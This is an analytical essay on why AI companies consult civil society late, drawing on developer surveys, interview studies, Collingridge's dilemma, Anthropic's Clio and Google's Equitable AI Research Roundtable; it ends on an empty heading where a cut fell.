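# Early outside feedback on AI systems: why companies consult civil society late, and how confidential review before release could work

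## What early feedback is and why its timing matters

Early-stage feedback on an AI system is comment from outside the company while the company can still change the system's purpose or drop the project. Companies more often ask for comment on a mature system, whose purpose, data and main design they have already fixed, so outsiders can affect only details, safeguards or the launch date. The difference matters a great deal to civil society, meaning organisations outside government and business that speak for a cause or a group of people, such as rights groups, unions and patient associations. Late comment can still help when such an organisation thinks a system works badly. But the organisation may think that nobody should build the system at all, and a company will find that opinion expensive to act on once there is something to look at.

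### From idea to release

Official guides divide AI development into different numbers of steps, but they put defining the problem at or near the start. The GSA, which provides purchasing and technology services to US federal agencies, begins its guide with understanding the problem and deciding whether AI will solve it. The FDA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the US, puts problem definition in the planning phase, before data collection.

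Suppose a retailer wants software to help it hire sales staff. At the idea stage it has at most a budget, and an outsider could still persuade it not to build the software. A union might argue that good salespeople leave because of the pay, which no software will fix. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) call a decision not to build a proposed system "non-development" and a decision to stop building or using one "abandonment".

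The next stage is problem formulation, which means deciding what problem the system will solve, for whom, and what it will predict or produce as a stand-in for that goal. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, point out that an employer cannot ask a model for "good" employees and has to pick something measurable, such as predicted sales figures. According to *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025), little or no technical work exists at this point, and the people making the decisions may include executives, lawyers and marketing staff as well as engineers. An outsider could still persuade the employer to predict something else, and the change would take only a few meetings.

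Then the retailer gathers data, such as records of past employees and what they sold. An outsider can object to the use of particular records, or notice that part-time staff are missing from them. The retailer could still change what the model predicts, but it would have to throw away data it has paid for. During training, when engineers fit the model to the records, the questions still open are narrower, such as which facts about an applicant the model may use. Once there is a prototype, outsiders can try the system for the first time. Their comments tend to become more exact but concern smaller matters, such as whether a manager should see a score or a ranking, and how a manager can override it. In testing before release, outsiders can find errors and press for safeguards, a narrower use or a delay. After release, they can report harm, campaign or go to court.

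Chappidi and Singh note that a company can abandon an AI system at any time, from early data collection to after deployment. The later it stops, the more it must write off. The GSA expects teams to revisit each step many times, so they could in principle reconsider the purpose late in the work, but rules and policies do little to encourage this. An MIT project used a language model to sort AI governance documents by the life-cycle stages they cover, and found that the documents mention risks most often in connection with deployment and operation.

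### How a business goal becomes a prediction

Passi and Barocas's account of problem formulation draws on six months in 2017 that one of them spent working as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company, taking notes and interviewing colleagues. They describe a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people with poor credit who want to finance a car and sells those details to dealers as "leads". CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

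The business team decided that a good lead was a person whom a dealer could finance. Dealers have different approval rules, so the task became predicting which dealer would finance which person. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the data scientists said they had too little data to work with. The teams turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as rough ranges, because US law barred it from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent. Business analysts then suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a score above 500 greatly improved the odds of approval. The task became predicting whether a person's score was above or below 500. The model did little better than chance for people near that line, and the company halted the project.

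Each of these steps was sensible, and each changed who stood to gain. Matching gives nearly everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, while the cut-off might exclude people who score below 500, even if dealers had lent to people like them before. But matching also repeats the dealers' past preferences, including their biases, and the cut-off might introduce dealers to people they used to pass over. Passi and Barocas do not think it is obvious which version is fairer, but they report that the teams never explicitly debated the ethics. Data, cost and business needs influenced the choice far more than anyone's values did.

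This is one project at one company, and Passi and Barocas chose it because the work of formulation was so visible there, although they saw similar dynamics in other projects. Still, it complicates the simple advice to consult early. A consumer group invited at the idea stage would have heard that CarCorp wanted better leads, and might well have had nothing to say. The decision worth arguing about came later, when the analysts proposed 500. According to an earlier white paper that Passi and Barocas quote, teams make many such decisions quickly, before they know whether the project will succeed, and seldom review them critically.

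A thorough test at the end often cannot catch a badly formulated problem. Some policing software, for example, uses arrests as a stand-in for crime. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the training and test records contain the same error, and the model passes because the test measures how well it predicts arrests rather than crime.

Other problem formulations are objectionable even when the model makes no errors. Passi and Barocas discuss American universities that use data to predict how large a discount each applicant needs to enroll. In one calculation they quote, a university splits a $20,000 scholarship, enough for one needy student, into four awards for wealthier applicants and takes in an extra $240,000 over four years. A more accurate model would only do this more efficiently. Saying that the money should go to the needy student is an objection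 to the premise, a comment that rejects the problem formulation itself, which complaints about the model's accuracy take for granted.

### Whom a company might ask

In the retailer's case, the manager who reads the scores is a user. The job applicant, who may never see the software, is an affected person. The union belongs to civil society. A technical firm that the retailer allows to test the model, or to check the retailer's claims about its safety, is an external evaluator. *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes similar distinctions. One person can belong to two of these groups.

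These groups can answer different questions. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 about its built-in feedback tools. About 76 percent had pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and 29 percent had written a comment. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve performance, and social or ethical concern ranked last among the listed motives. The sample was young, mostly male and not representative of users in general. Regardless of the sample, only people who used ChatGPT saw the buttons, so nonusers could not comment through them. A button under an answer also does not prompt people to discuss what the product is for.

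External evaluators can come closer to examining a system's purpose. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a framework in which outside assessors ask whether the problem formulation is good and supported by evidence. But the grades depend largely on whether the team had a deliberate and well-founded way of translating the business problem into a technical one. The university in the scholarship example might score very well on that. Saying that the goal itself is out of bounds is closer to the role that NIST's *Audience* (2023) gives to civil society, affected people and others, who can "designate boundaries for AI operation", including legal and ethical ones.

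### Being asked and having influence

Inviting people early is worth little if their feedback can't affect the result. The standard way to describe how much influence participants have is a ladder that the planner Sherry Arnstein based on American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) has eight rungs, ordered by how much power citizens have over the result. The two lowest, manipulation and therapy, are not participation at all. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, citizens can hear and speak, but officials keep the decision. Citizens get a real share in deciding only on the top three, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

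Arnstein observed that people who get their information late in planning have little opportunity to influence the programme. At a meeting in New Haven, residents asked why they had taken no part in drawing up a proposal for federal money, and the director replied that they would be deeply involved once the money came. In Denver, by contrast, planners assumed that poor residents who shopped at expensive local stores needed consumer education. The residents explained that the storekeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, which few others in the neighbourhood would do. The two sides agreed to replace the education programme with credit institutions. This was consultation, a fairly low rung on Arnstein's ladder, but it changed how the planners defined the problem because they had not yet built anything and were willing to listen.

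Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, brought to AI the related worry about "participation-washing", which means presenting consultation that had no influence as evidence that the public had a say. They contrast short-term consultation with long-term partnership, and give intellectual property as one reason companies avoid partnership. In *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024), the more demanding kind of participation extends to whether a model should exist at all. Most efforts stop well short of that. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Producing AI*, found in a literature review that developers often bring outsiders in for a single phase and leave experts to define the problem. They propose starting with "co-framing", a phase in which citizens help define the problem.

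### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a scholar of technology and society, described a problem that gives serious reason to doubt that such early consultation can work, even at a company with the best intentions. Early in the life of a technology, people could control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

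The second half of the dilemma arises partly because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts it, constituencies grow up around a technology and want it to continue. For a company's product, these might be the team whose jobs depend on it and the customer who has already signed a contract for it. The first half is a problem for outsiders. A rights group that reads a one-page description of an idea has to guess at its effects, and the company can fairly reply that the guess is speculation.

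*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out: keep regulation flexible enough to follow new knowledge, or try to predict the possible futures early. Collingridge leaned towards flexibility. He advised keeping several options open and, when nobody knows how much a mistake will cost to fix, preferring options with low fixed costs. For an AI project, that would favour a small trial over a large purchase of data. Genus and Stirling also conclude from his work that knowledge of similar past decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes. A tenants' association may have such knowledge of earlier screening tools, even though it cannot know how an unbuilt one will behave.

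The dilemma also weighs less on objections to a system's purpose than on objections to its effects. It may take a prototype to find out whether a hiring model will turn away older applicants, but anyone can ask on the first day whether a university should spend its aid budget on applicants who can already pay. Many real objections mix the two, but early comment should still be most useful on the purpose, which late comment can hardly change. Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for never explaining how to identify the affected parties in advance or make sure that they have any influence, problems that any attempt to organise early comment also faces.

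### The selection problem

Because of a selection problem, a count of objections in past reviews probably understates how often outsiders would object to the premise of an AI system. Companies choose which systems outsiders see, and if they hold back the most contestable projects, the record of outside review leaves those projects out.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. A company has ten projects, four of which have a premise that civil society groups would reject. It shows outsiders only finished systems. Of those four projects, it drops two, finishes one for a private client without consulting outsiders, and finishes the last and sends it out for review. Of the other six, it drops one and sends out five.

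| | All projects | Systems outsiders saw |
|---|---|---|
| Premise outsiders would reject | 4 | 1 |
| Premise outsiders would accept | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 6 |
| Share with a contestable premise | 40% | 17% |

Even the 17 percent figure holds only if the reviewers of that one system speak up about its purpose. They are looking at a finished product, and the company has probably asked them about safeguards. If they answer only that question, the record will contain no objection to the system's purpose. Managers who read it could conclude in good faith that outsiders rarely object to the company's aims, and see no reason to consult them earlier next time.

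The gap between 40 and 17 percent arises only if contestable projects are less likely than others to reach reviewers. If the company had picked six of its ten projects at random, reviewers would have seen 2.4 contestable ones on average, which is still 40 percent. The projects abandoned early may be close to a random sample. Chappidi and Singh found that organisations often abandon AI systems for reasons unrelated to ethics, and CarCorp gave up because it could not get a model that worked. The company's choice of which projects to show is more likely to be biased, because it has little to gain from asking critics about the project they are most likely to condemn. Choosing at random would remove that bias, but reviewers would still be looking at finished systems.

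## What developers say about whom they consult and when

Developers who consult outsiders mostly ask people who might use or buy the system, usually once they have something to show. The most detailed evidence comes from *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025), which compares the recommendations in official guidance with what AI developers said about their own projects. Because this evidence comes from developers rather than outside reviewers, it also covers systems that no outsider ever saw, which avoids part of the selection problem.

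### What the guidance recommends

Kallina and colleagues read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, including the OECD, UNESCO, the World Health Organization and Amnesty International, and noted why each organisation wanted developers to involve outsiders. Twenty-six of the 29 wanted to shift some decisions towards the people AI affects. Kallina and colleagues count decisions about which kinds of AI to develop among these. Twenty-six also wanted developers to understand the setting in which a system would operate. Twenty-two hoped for better warning of risks, 16 for more public understanding and trust, and 15 for public scrutiny.

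Almost all of these organisations therefore want a kind of influence that comment on a mature system cannot give.

### Whom developers involved

The survey had 130 respondents who said they worked on AI. Each answered most questions about one particular system, so that they would report what had happened rather than what they considered good practice. The outsiders they involved most often were typical end users (58 percent), followed by experts in the field where the system would operate (23 percent). Only 4 percent involved the general public, although 28 percent expected their system to affect it. Eleven percent involved affected non-users, such as job applicants scored by hiring software, although 32 percent expected their system to affect such people.

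The figures in each of those pairs could describe different projects. Looking only at the respondents who expected their system to affect a group is more informative, and the published percentages are precise enough to calculate the number of respondents.

| Group | Respondents who expected to affect it | Of these, respondents who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical end users | 97 | 60 |
| Affected non-users | 42 | 6 |
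| General public | 37 | 3 |

Kallina and colleagues tested whether developers were more likely to involve a group they expected to affect, and found no significant difference. In the case of the public, this result means little, because only five respondents in the survey had involved the public, too few for such a test to detect much. The low counts are stronger evidence, since 34 of the 37 developers who expected to affect the public did not involve it.

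The published results do not list civil society separately. A union or a patient association might be counted as a domain expert, as a representative of the public or not at all, so the survey cannot show how often developers consult such organisations.

Respondents gave mostly commercial reasons for involving people. They wanted to understand needs (58 percent) and concerns (52 percent), make the system easier to use (48 percent) or fit it better to customers' expectations (41 percent). Only 11 percent wanted to give the people affected some control. The methods match these aims. The most common were prototype testing (42 percent) and usability testing (41 percent), in which people try the system while developers watch where they get stuck. Both require something to test, so they usually take place when the system is mature.

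Regulation seems to have brought in mainly lawyers and external evaluators, rather than the public. Among respondents whose systems were for regulated industries, 59 percent involved their own legal or compliance team and 17 percent involved an outside party to assess risk, compared with 29 and 2 percent in unregulated industries. The public took part in about 3 percent of the regulated projects and 5 percent of the others.

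### Objectives from above and unwelcome answers

Ten of the respondents also gave interviews of about an hour. Eight of them said most of their contact with outsiders came late, once they had, as one put it, "something that we can give away or show". When they involved outsiders earlier, they consulted a few people a few times.

None of the ten had worked out a system's objective together with its intended users or with the non-users it would affect. Nearly all said that their own management or a customer's management had set the objective, often through a process they found unclear. Three used outside comments to check whether such an objective was worth pursuing. These cases come closest to early-stage feedback, because the comments could in principle have ended the project.

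The people who meet outsiders therefore seldom choose the product's purpose. If someone in a usability test says that nobody should build the product, the designer running the test would have to take that message to managers who have already decided to build it. Nearly half of the interviewees said the main difficulty was getting colleagues to act on outsiders' feedback.

Some managers would rather not hear outside feedback. Seven of the ten interviewees said that outsiders' comments might contradict what managers or colleagues already believed about the product. A technical worker at a large software company warned that "we're going to get answers we don't want" and described pressure to produce the desired answers. He had also identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, and his management had responded only to the prospect of bad press. Another interviewee, a manager at a company with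 more than 25,000 employees, said that people were "managing egos and careers".

This evidence has limits. Ninety-nine of the 130 respondents came from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Prolific could not filter for AI practitioners, so Kallina and colleagues relied on related job skills and their own screening questions. A quarter of the respondents had worked on AI for less than a year, and 84 percent lived in Europe. Half of the interviewees worked at organisations with at most 100 people. We cannot assume that more than a few of the participants work at leading AI labs.

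Kallina and colleagues point out that their recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who care about it, and ordinary practice may be worse. That is plausible for ordinary companies. The largest labs, however, have policy staff whose job includes talking to outside organisations, so they may consult civil society more than a small software firm does, though a survey like this one can't be used to tell whether they do.

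### Evidence from the labs, and from newer studies

For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that takes no money from technology companies, spoke to people closer to the leading companies, but earlier. Between September 2022 and January 2023 they interviewed nine people at commercial AI labs and three outside specialists. ChatGPT appeared halfway through, so the interviews describe the industry just before it expanded greatly.

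The interviewees liked the idea of public participation but had seen little of it. They most often mentioned consulting outsiders, generally experts, about a product's design or usability. They said that deeper participation took too much time and money, and that few of their colleagues knew how to do it. Nobody had clear responsibility for it, so a team that tried it might never learn that another team had done the same. Companies also saw little reason to publish what they had learned, and one interviewee thought that even the details of a consultation method might count as intellectual property.

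One worker at a large company recalled being told to go back to the participants and "get a different answer". The same person described colleagues who treated a conversation with a few Black people as proof that a product was fair. This is one insider's account of participation washing, but it resembles what the software worker told Kallina and colleagues.

Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations, mostly to people with a known interest in the subject, but most of those who agreed felt unable to report on their company's work in this area. Groves and colleagues conclude that the most likely explanation is that the companies were doing little such work.

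*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI, published up to August 2025. It finds little evidence that companies involved even end users in checking AI for harm before 2022. Since 2023, more companies have asked users to help test and audit their systems, but usually after the team has settled the core features. The review cites three studies from 2023 and 2024 for this timing.

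Passi and Barocas had found that teams seldom discussed fairness when defining a problem. But in several studies from 2024 and 2025, teams looked for biased data and unequal effects at that stage. Someone at CarCorp might now ask whom a cut-off score of 500 would exclude. That would be an improvement, but the person asking would be an employee and would still be assuming that the company should score people.

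These studies most often mention outsiders who are end users, domain experts or workers who label training data. Civil society appears mainly among the policy experts who help companies prepare for regulation. The evidence is weakest for the companies whose systems reach the most people. Deng and colleagues note that researchers have hardly studied this kind of work at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose speed and high stakes may produce different habits.

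Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers the disclosures of 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, 72 percent of which do not report any assessment of their AI's impact. Many of the companies use AI rather than develop it, and some may assess its impact without publishing the assessment, but outsiders cannot comment on an assessment they do not know exists.

### Five incentives

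Companies consult civil society late because of at least five incentives, not just the desire for money. A remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

Revenue explains much of whom companies consult. Future customers can tell a company what they will pay for, while a union that speaks for job applicants buys nothing, and an objection to a product's basic premise threatens all the income from it. Deng and colleagues report that in some companies, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers asked for it. A rights group may therefore have more influence through a company's customers than by writing to the company.

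But revenue cannot be the whole explanation, because public agencies with no product to sell behave similarly. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines a tool that Allegheny County in the US has used since 2016 to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. The official evaluation of the process names caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge among those involved. The families appear as data subjects. The process had filtered out any questioning of the tool's premise before participation began.

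Legal exposure is the incentive most likely to lead companies to consult. Only 28 percent of Kallina and colleagues' respondents involved people to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked it as their second most important reason. Deng and colleagues find that even the expectation of new rules can lead a company to hire staff and set up reviews. They also warn of symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts a procedure that satisfies a court without changing what the company does. A consultation about a mature system could serve that purpose well. Early comment also carries a legal risk. A cautious lawyer might prefer never to receive a letter warning the company not to build something, because it would look bad in a later lawsuit.

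Delay matters most near the end of a project. Employees who argue for work on harms often meet resistance from leaders when that work would cost money or postpone a launch, according to Deng and colleagues. This pressure is greatest at start-ups, because they may run out of money first. It should favour early comment, since a two-week discussion before anyone has promised a launch date costs much less than a later redesign. But a company has to pay for the discussion immediately and may never need the redesign.

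There is less direct evidence that companies fear leaks than one might expect. Deng and colleagues report that leaders are often reluctant to show experimental features to outside users without a clear process for handling the risks. In Groves and colleagues' interviews, the worry about intellectual property concerned publishing a consultation method afterwards, not a reviewer revealing an unannounced product. Companies surely do fear such leaks, but a promise of secrecy addresses only that fear. A manager who expects an unwelcome answer will still have a reason not to ask for feedback.

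Careers are the remaining incentive, and they can pull against the company's own interest.

### When review pays the company but not the manager

Suppose a company plans to sell software that scores job applicants. In this example, with invented figures, the product has an 80 percent chance of causing no serious dispute and earning $10 million. It has a 20 percent chance of provoking so much opposition to its premise that the company has to withdraw it, at a total loss of $20 million. On average, the project is worth 0.8 × $10 million − 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million.

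An early review by civil society would cost $500,000. This example assumes that the review would reveal half of the bad premises, that the company would then drop the project before spending anything else, and that the review would never stop a sound project. The chance of the $20 million loss falls to 10 percent, and the project's expected value is now $5.5 million (0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 − 0.5).

The manager who sponsors the project gets a $100,000 bonus when it launches. If the company withdraws the product two years later, the manager has by then moved to another post and keeps the money.

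| | Without early review | With early review |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of launch | 100% | 90% |
| Chance of a costly withdrawal | 20% | 10% |
| Average result for the company | $4 million | $5.5 million |
| Average bonus for the manager | $100,000 | $90,000 |

The review is worth $1.5 million to the company but costs the manager $10,000. The manager could decide against it without being cynical, because most people who sponsor a project believe in it and can easily think that outsiders would not understand.

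Paying the bonus only if the product is still on sale after two years would not be enough to make the manager want the review. The manager would expect $80,000 with or without it, because the review stops only projects that would have failed anyway. The company would also have to reward a well-judged decision to stop. A payment of $30,000 for dropping a project after review would raise that expected amount to $83,000.

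The company gains only if the review is fairly accurate. Each sound project the review stops costs the company $10 million, so the gain would disappear if reviewers talked the company out of nearly one in five sound projects. Managers who distrust outside critics may believe the true rate is higher, and no good data exist to prove them wrong.

Kallina and colleagues' interviewees did not describe their bonuses, so this calculation only illustrates how the conflict could work. But it fits their reports of employees who wanted wider consultation and could not get it. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), another interview study, also finds that a lack of goodwill is not the only cause, and calls participatory ideals "structurally unachievable in the status quo". That conclusion may be too pessimistic, since a company can change how it pays its managers.

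### The case for waiting

Companies also have good reasons to wait. People give better feedback on things they can see. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that working in a product team brought "much clearer feedback" because the conversation had definite goals. The researchers also heard about a project that gathered members of the public to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The exercise lacked focus and the company saw no useful result, an experience that will make managers reluctant to try again.

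The argument is stronger for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Outsiders can comment early on a system's purpose only if it has a specific one. CarCorp's model was meant to make one kind of prediction about one kind of person, and a consumer group could have argued about that purpose. When a company starts to train a general-purpose model, nobody knows which hospitals, schools or employers will use it, or for what, so a patient association could only list things that might go wrong. This is an especially severe case of Collingridge's dilemma. Three of Groves and colleagues' interviewees raised the lack of a clear context themselves.

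However, the argument does not cover every decision about such a model. One interviewee mentioned people who had put pictures online in 2007 and could not have known that a company would train a model on them. An artists' union can object to that at the start of the project, whatever the model is for. The model also gets a purpose later, when someone decides to turn it into a tutor, a companion or a tool for screening job applicants. Outsiders could comment on that decision, which is a problem formulation like any other, before anyone builds the product.

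Often one company trains a model and another builds a product on it. Deng and colleagues report that the first may not see how people use the model, while the second knows little about how it was made. Civil society groups would then need to speak to both, and the second may be a start-up with nobody to respond to them. This makes early comment on general-purpose models harder to organise. Asking a patient association whether to train on a particular set of records is much better than asking what it thinks of the company's next model.

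Outside groups also have little time. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which teams tried to bring in domain experts but failed because their schedules did not match and there was too little money to pay the experts. Doctors and pharmacists could rarely attend several sessions. Small charities are probably in a worse position, since they often have no staff assigned to read technical proposals. If a company drops half its ideas for its own reasons, half the time a charity spends on early comment goes to abandoned projects, a risk that is lower when the charity comments on a mature system.

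But an hour spent on a mature system also gives a charity less influence. A charity with ten hours to spare might reasonably prefer to spend them on two undecided projects rather than ten finished ones, though it can hardly do so while companies mostly offer finished ones. Some developers also hold back for ethical reasons. Many of Groves and colleagues' interviewees worried about exploiting people from disadvantaged communities and felt they lacked the resources to do deeper work properly.

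### A counterexample: Clio

At least one leading lab, Anthropic, says that it consulted civil society while a system was still in development. The system, Clio, uses a Claude model to summarise large numbers of conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, and sort them into groups, so that staff can study how people use the assistant without reading the conversations. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) write that they sought comments from experts on privacy, safety and civil liberties throughout the work, and that they also met several civil society organisations and made adjustments in response.

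In seeking outside comments on Clio, Anthropic did more than most developers in the surveys reported doing. The outsiders were not customers or hired testers. In response to their comments, Anthropic extended its checks of how well Clio handles different languages, explained the privacy protections more clearly and identified topics for further research.

All of these changes concern how Clio works, how Anthropic explains it or what to study next. Tamkin and colleagues themselves answer the obvious objection to the premise, that a company should not analyse its users' private conversations at all, even in summary. They argue that tests before release cannot anticipate every misuse, that the underlying techniques are already common, and that the privacy protections and the benefit to society justify the tool. They do not report whether any of the experts disagreed.

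The experts had something to disagree about, because Anthropic leaves out some of Clio's privacy steps when using it to look for abuse, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The company has banned accounts after such investigations. The experts discussed government access to data, which bears on whether anyone should compile summaries like Clio's at all, but Tamkin and colleagues do not connect that discussion to any change in the design.

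The incentives in this case were also unusually favourable. Clio was not a product for sale, so an objection would not directly threaten sales. Anthropic meant to publish the method, which made leaks less of a worry. It had a strong reason to consult privacy experts early, because users who felt spied on might leave, and Tamkin and colleagues list the loss of trust among the risks. However, Anthropic also published figures on how people use Claude, even though it thought they might help its competitors.

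Clio therefore shows that consultation during development is practical at a leading lab, at least for a project like this one. It is weaker evidence that outsiders could have stopped the project. The account comes from the company, and Tamkin and colleagues' description of the consultation names no organisation and gives no date for the first meeting, so it is hard to know which decisions were still open when the experts arrived. A project that Anthropic dropped or repurposed after such a meeting would be better evidence, but a company has little reason to publish a paper about one.

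## Google's standing roundtable with equity experts

In 2019 Google set up the Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR), a group of outside experts on inequality who meet its researchers regularly and comment on AI projects that Google's teams bring to them. Anthropic's consultation with outsiders on Clio, by contrast, lasted for one project. *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)* (Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues, 2023) describes the roundtable's first four years but identifies the host only as "a large tech firm". *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Smith-Loud, 2023) names Google and lists the partner organisations.

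### Members and pay

The organisers are Google researchers, several of whom used to work in civil rights or for nonprofits. They looked for people who had researched fairness in fields such as education, law, criminal justice and economic development. The partners in 2023 included PolicyLink and The Education Trust–West, two American advocacy groups, and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. Several others were university centres, which study inequality but do not necessarily represent any group of people. The list includes no union or patient association, so only part of the roundtable is civil society in the usual sense.

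Google chose the roundtable's members. In *What made me want to fight for fair AI*, Murphy Gray (2021) recalls launching the roundtable with Smith-Loud and mentions an earlier internship at PolicyLink. Connections like this make frank conversations easier to start, but a company that recruits through them will probably miss critics it does not already know.

Google pays the members for their time and expertise. Smith-Loud and colleagues describe the pay as fair and in line with the market, but give no amounts. Payment helps small organisations make time to take part, but it also gives members something to lose by falling out with Google. Nothing in the published account suggests that anyone held back criticism for this reason, but without the amounts it is hard to say how strong the temptation would be.

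### How a team prepares a session

In the first year, members mostly discussed general subjects, such as racial equity in big data and how to document datasets. One result was a worksheet for Google employees who wanted advice on fairer research. Both sides then became more interested in particular technologies, and product teams started to bring their own work.

A team begins by taking its questions to the organisers, such as which harms to deal with first or how the harms differ between uses of the product. The organisers help the team write a presentation and discussion questions, and find a time when the members can meet. At the session the team explains the background, shows real examples of how the product works and describes any failures it has already found. Smith-Loud and colleagues variously describe the meetings as monthly, bi-monthly and quarterly, so the schedule may have changed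 over the years.

Afterwards the organisers share notes with everyone and often meet the team again. Some sessions lead to sets of test questions designed to make a model fail, and others to changes in user controls or in how a team thinks about fairness.

The roundtable has no veto and no formal place in Google's approval process. Teams come voluntarily or because Google's internal reviewers refer them. Referral is the only part of the arrangement that could reduce the selection problem, because it can bring in projects whose teams would not have volunteered them. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes hundreds of internal ethics reviews that year, so the reviewers would have had plenty of projects to refer, but the number they did refer is not public.

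### The request to approve demographic estimates

Some teams wanted to test whether products worked equally well for different groups of people, which required knowing who belonged to which group. A company that does not know its users' race or gender can try to estimate it, and these teams asked the roundtable's members to validate various estimation methods.

The members' deeper concern was whether people could trust a large technology company to collect such data and keep it safe, given the history of harmful uses of data. This is an objection to collecting the data at all, so a better method of estimation would not answer it. For someone who does not want Google to guess their race, a more accurate guess may even be worse.

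Without demographic data, however, a team cannot easily discover that, for example, its speech recognition fails more often for Black speakers. It could test the product on paid volunteers who state their own race, which would leave ordinary users alone but cover fewer of the situations in which people use the product. Smith-Loud and colleagues do not say whether anyone suggested this, or whether the teams dropped the estimates, changed them or went ahead. They claim only that the discussion "at least exposed technical teams to alternative ways of looking at the problem".

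### The list of harms from a text-to-image system

A research team building a system that makes pictures from written descriptions brought the members a preliminary list of uses and harms. It asked them to confirm that it had correctly identified the harms, their severity and the groups most likely to suffer them. Before discussing the list, the members explained the kinds of harm that marginalised people already experience, and how these reappear in AI systems for health care, hiring, surveillance and the courts.

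That probably helped the team understand its list better, but there is no sign that the members questioned the project. They could have asked whether Google should build a tool for making realistic pictures of people, or train one on artists' work without the artists' permission. But the team had asked about a list of harms, and listing a product's harms means taking the product for granted. Smith-Loud and colleagues report no change to the system, or even to the list.

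The teams with the demographic estimates had also asked a narrow question, but the members still challenged its premise. The members may have responded differently because estimating someone's race is a specific act that a person can find acceptable or not, while an image generator, like other general-purpose models, has no single purpose to object to.

### What the organisers' account can establish

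Nine people from Google and eight from outside organisations wrote the evaluation, drawing on their own experience and on records such as presentations and meeting notes. Having the members as co-authors is useful, since they could presumably have corrected an account that made Google look too good. But they had also given years to the project, and Google was paying them. The product teams would know best whether a session changed a product, but Smith-Loud and colleagues do not report interviewing any of them.

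The organisers write that teams may respond to comments by "pivoting away from problematic use cases". That would be a considerable achievement for a group without a veto, but they give no example. Commercial secrecy might explain the omission, but readers can't tell whether any team has made such a change. But the organisers admit that the expected results were "ill-defined" at the start, and say that they cared more about sharing knowledge than about changing products. The sessions they describe fit that aim fairly well.

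### How early the members saw projects

Smith-Loud and colleagues say that teams show "early stage" research and products to the roundtable, and that members have contributed at every stage from problem formulation to deployment. But they also say that "in an ideal situation" attention to fairness would come at the very beginning, while teams are still looking for problems to solve. The simplest explanation is that "early" usually meant before launch. A team can show how its product works and where it has failed only after building a working version. The text-to-image team may have come sooner than most, since its list of uses was still preliminary, but it was already building the system. None of the sessions described in detail took place before a team had decided what to make.

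In 2022 Google was offering its own product and research teams a "Moral Imagination" workshop early in their planning, and had held 34 of them. According to Google, feedback from participants showed that the workshops influenced product and research strategies. Inviting two roundtable members to each workshop would have cost little money, but it would have shown them Google's plans when they were most secret.

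### Med-PaLM 2, and the roundtable since 2023

The roundtable's best-documented effect is on later work on Med-PaLM 2, a Google language model that answers medical questions. An earlier evaluation had relied on a single question about demographic bias, and Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues wanted a better way to judge whether the model's answers were biased (*A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, 2024). They held two sessions with the roundtable, which then had nine members, all based in the United States. In small groups, the members listed possible benefits and harms of using such models for medical questions, discussed which communities might be vulnerable, and looked for gaps in an existing list of harms. They also commented on several drafts of the form that raters would fill in.

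Because of these discussions, the form asked whether an answer was biased at all and then about particular kinds of bias, such as stereotyping. Raters who used the new forms reported substantially more bias than raters had in the earlier evaluation. But when Med-PaLM 2 repeated a misconception about differences in skin thickness between Black and white patients, only one of five physicians and one of five health equity experts flagged the answer.

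In this case, one can trace the members' comments to something that Google used and published. But the model already existed, and only the way Google measured it changed. The members acted much like external evaluators, except that they helped design the test and other people carried it out. Pfohl and colleagues do not mention any discussion of whether Google should offer a model that answers patients' medical questions.

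It is unclear whether the roundtable still meets. The Med-PaLM 2 paper seems to be the latest publication about its work, and it is also the newest paper listed on the lead organiser's Google Research staff page, *Jamila Smith-Loud*. An undated profile, *Dr. Jamila Smith-Loud*, covers the work of the Google lab she heads without mentioning the roundtable, though short profiles leave out a lot. Google does not appear to have announced that the roundtable has closed, and it would not need to, because no product has to pass through the roundtable before launch.

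### Drawing the causes before choosing a model

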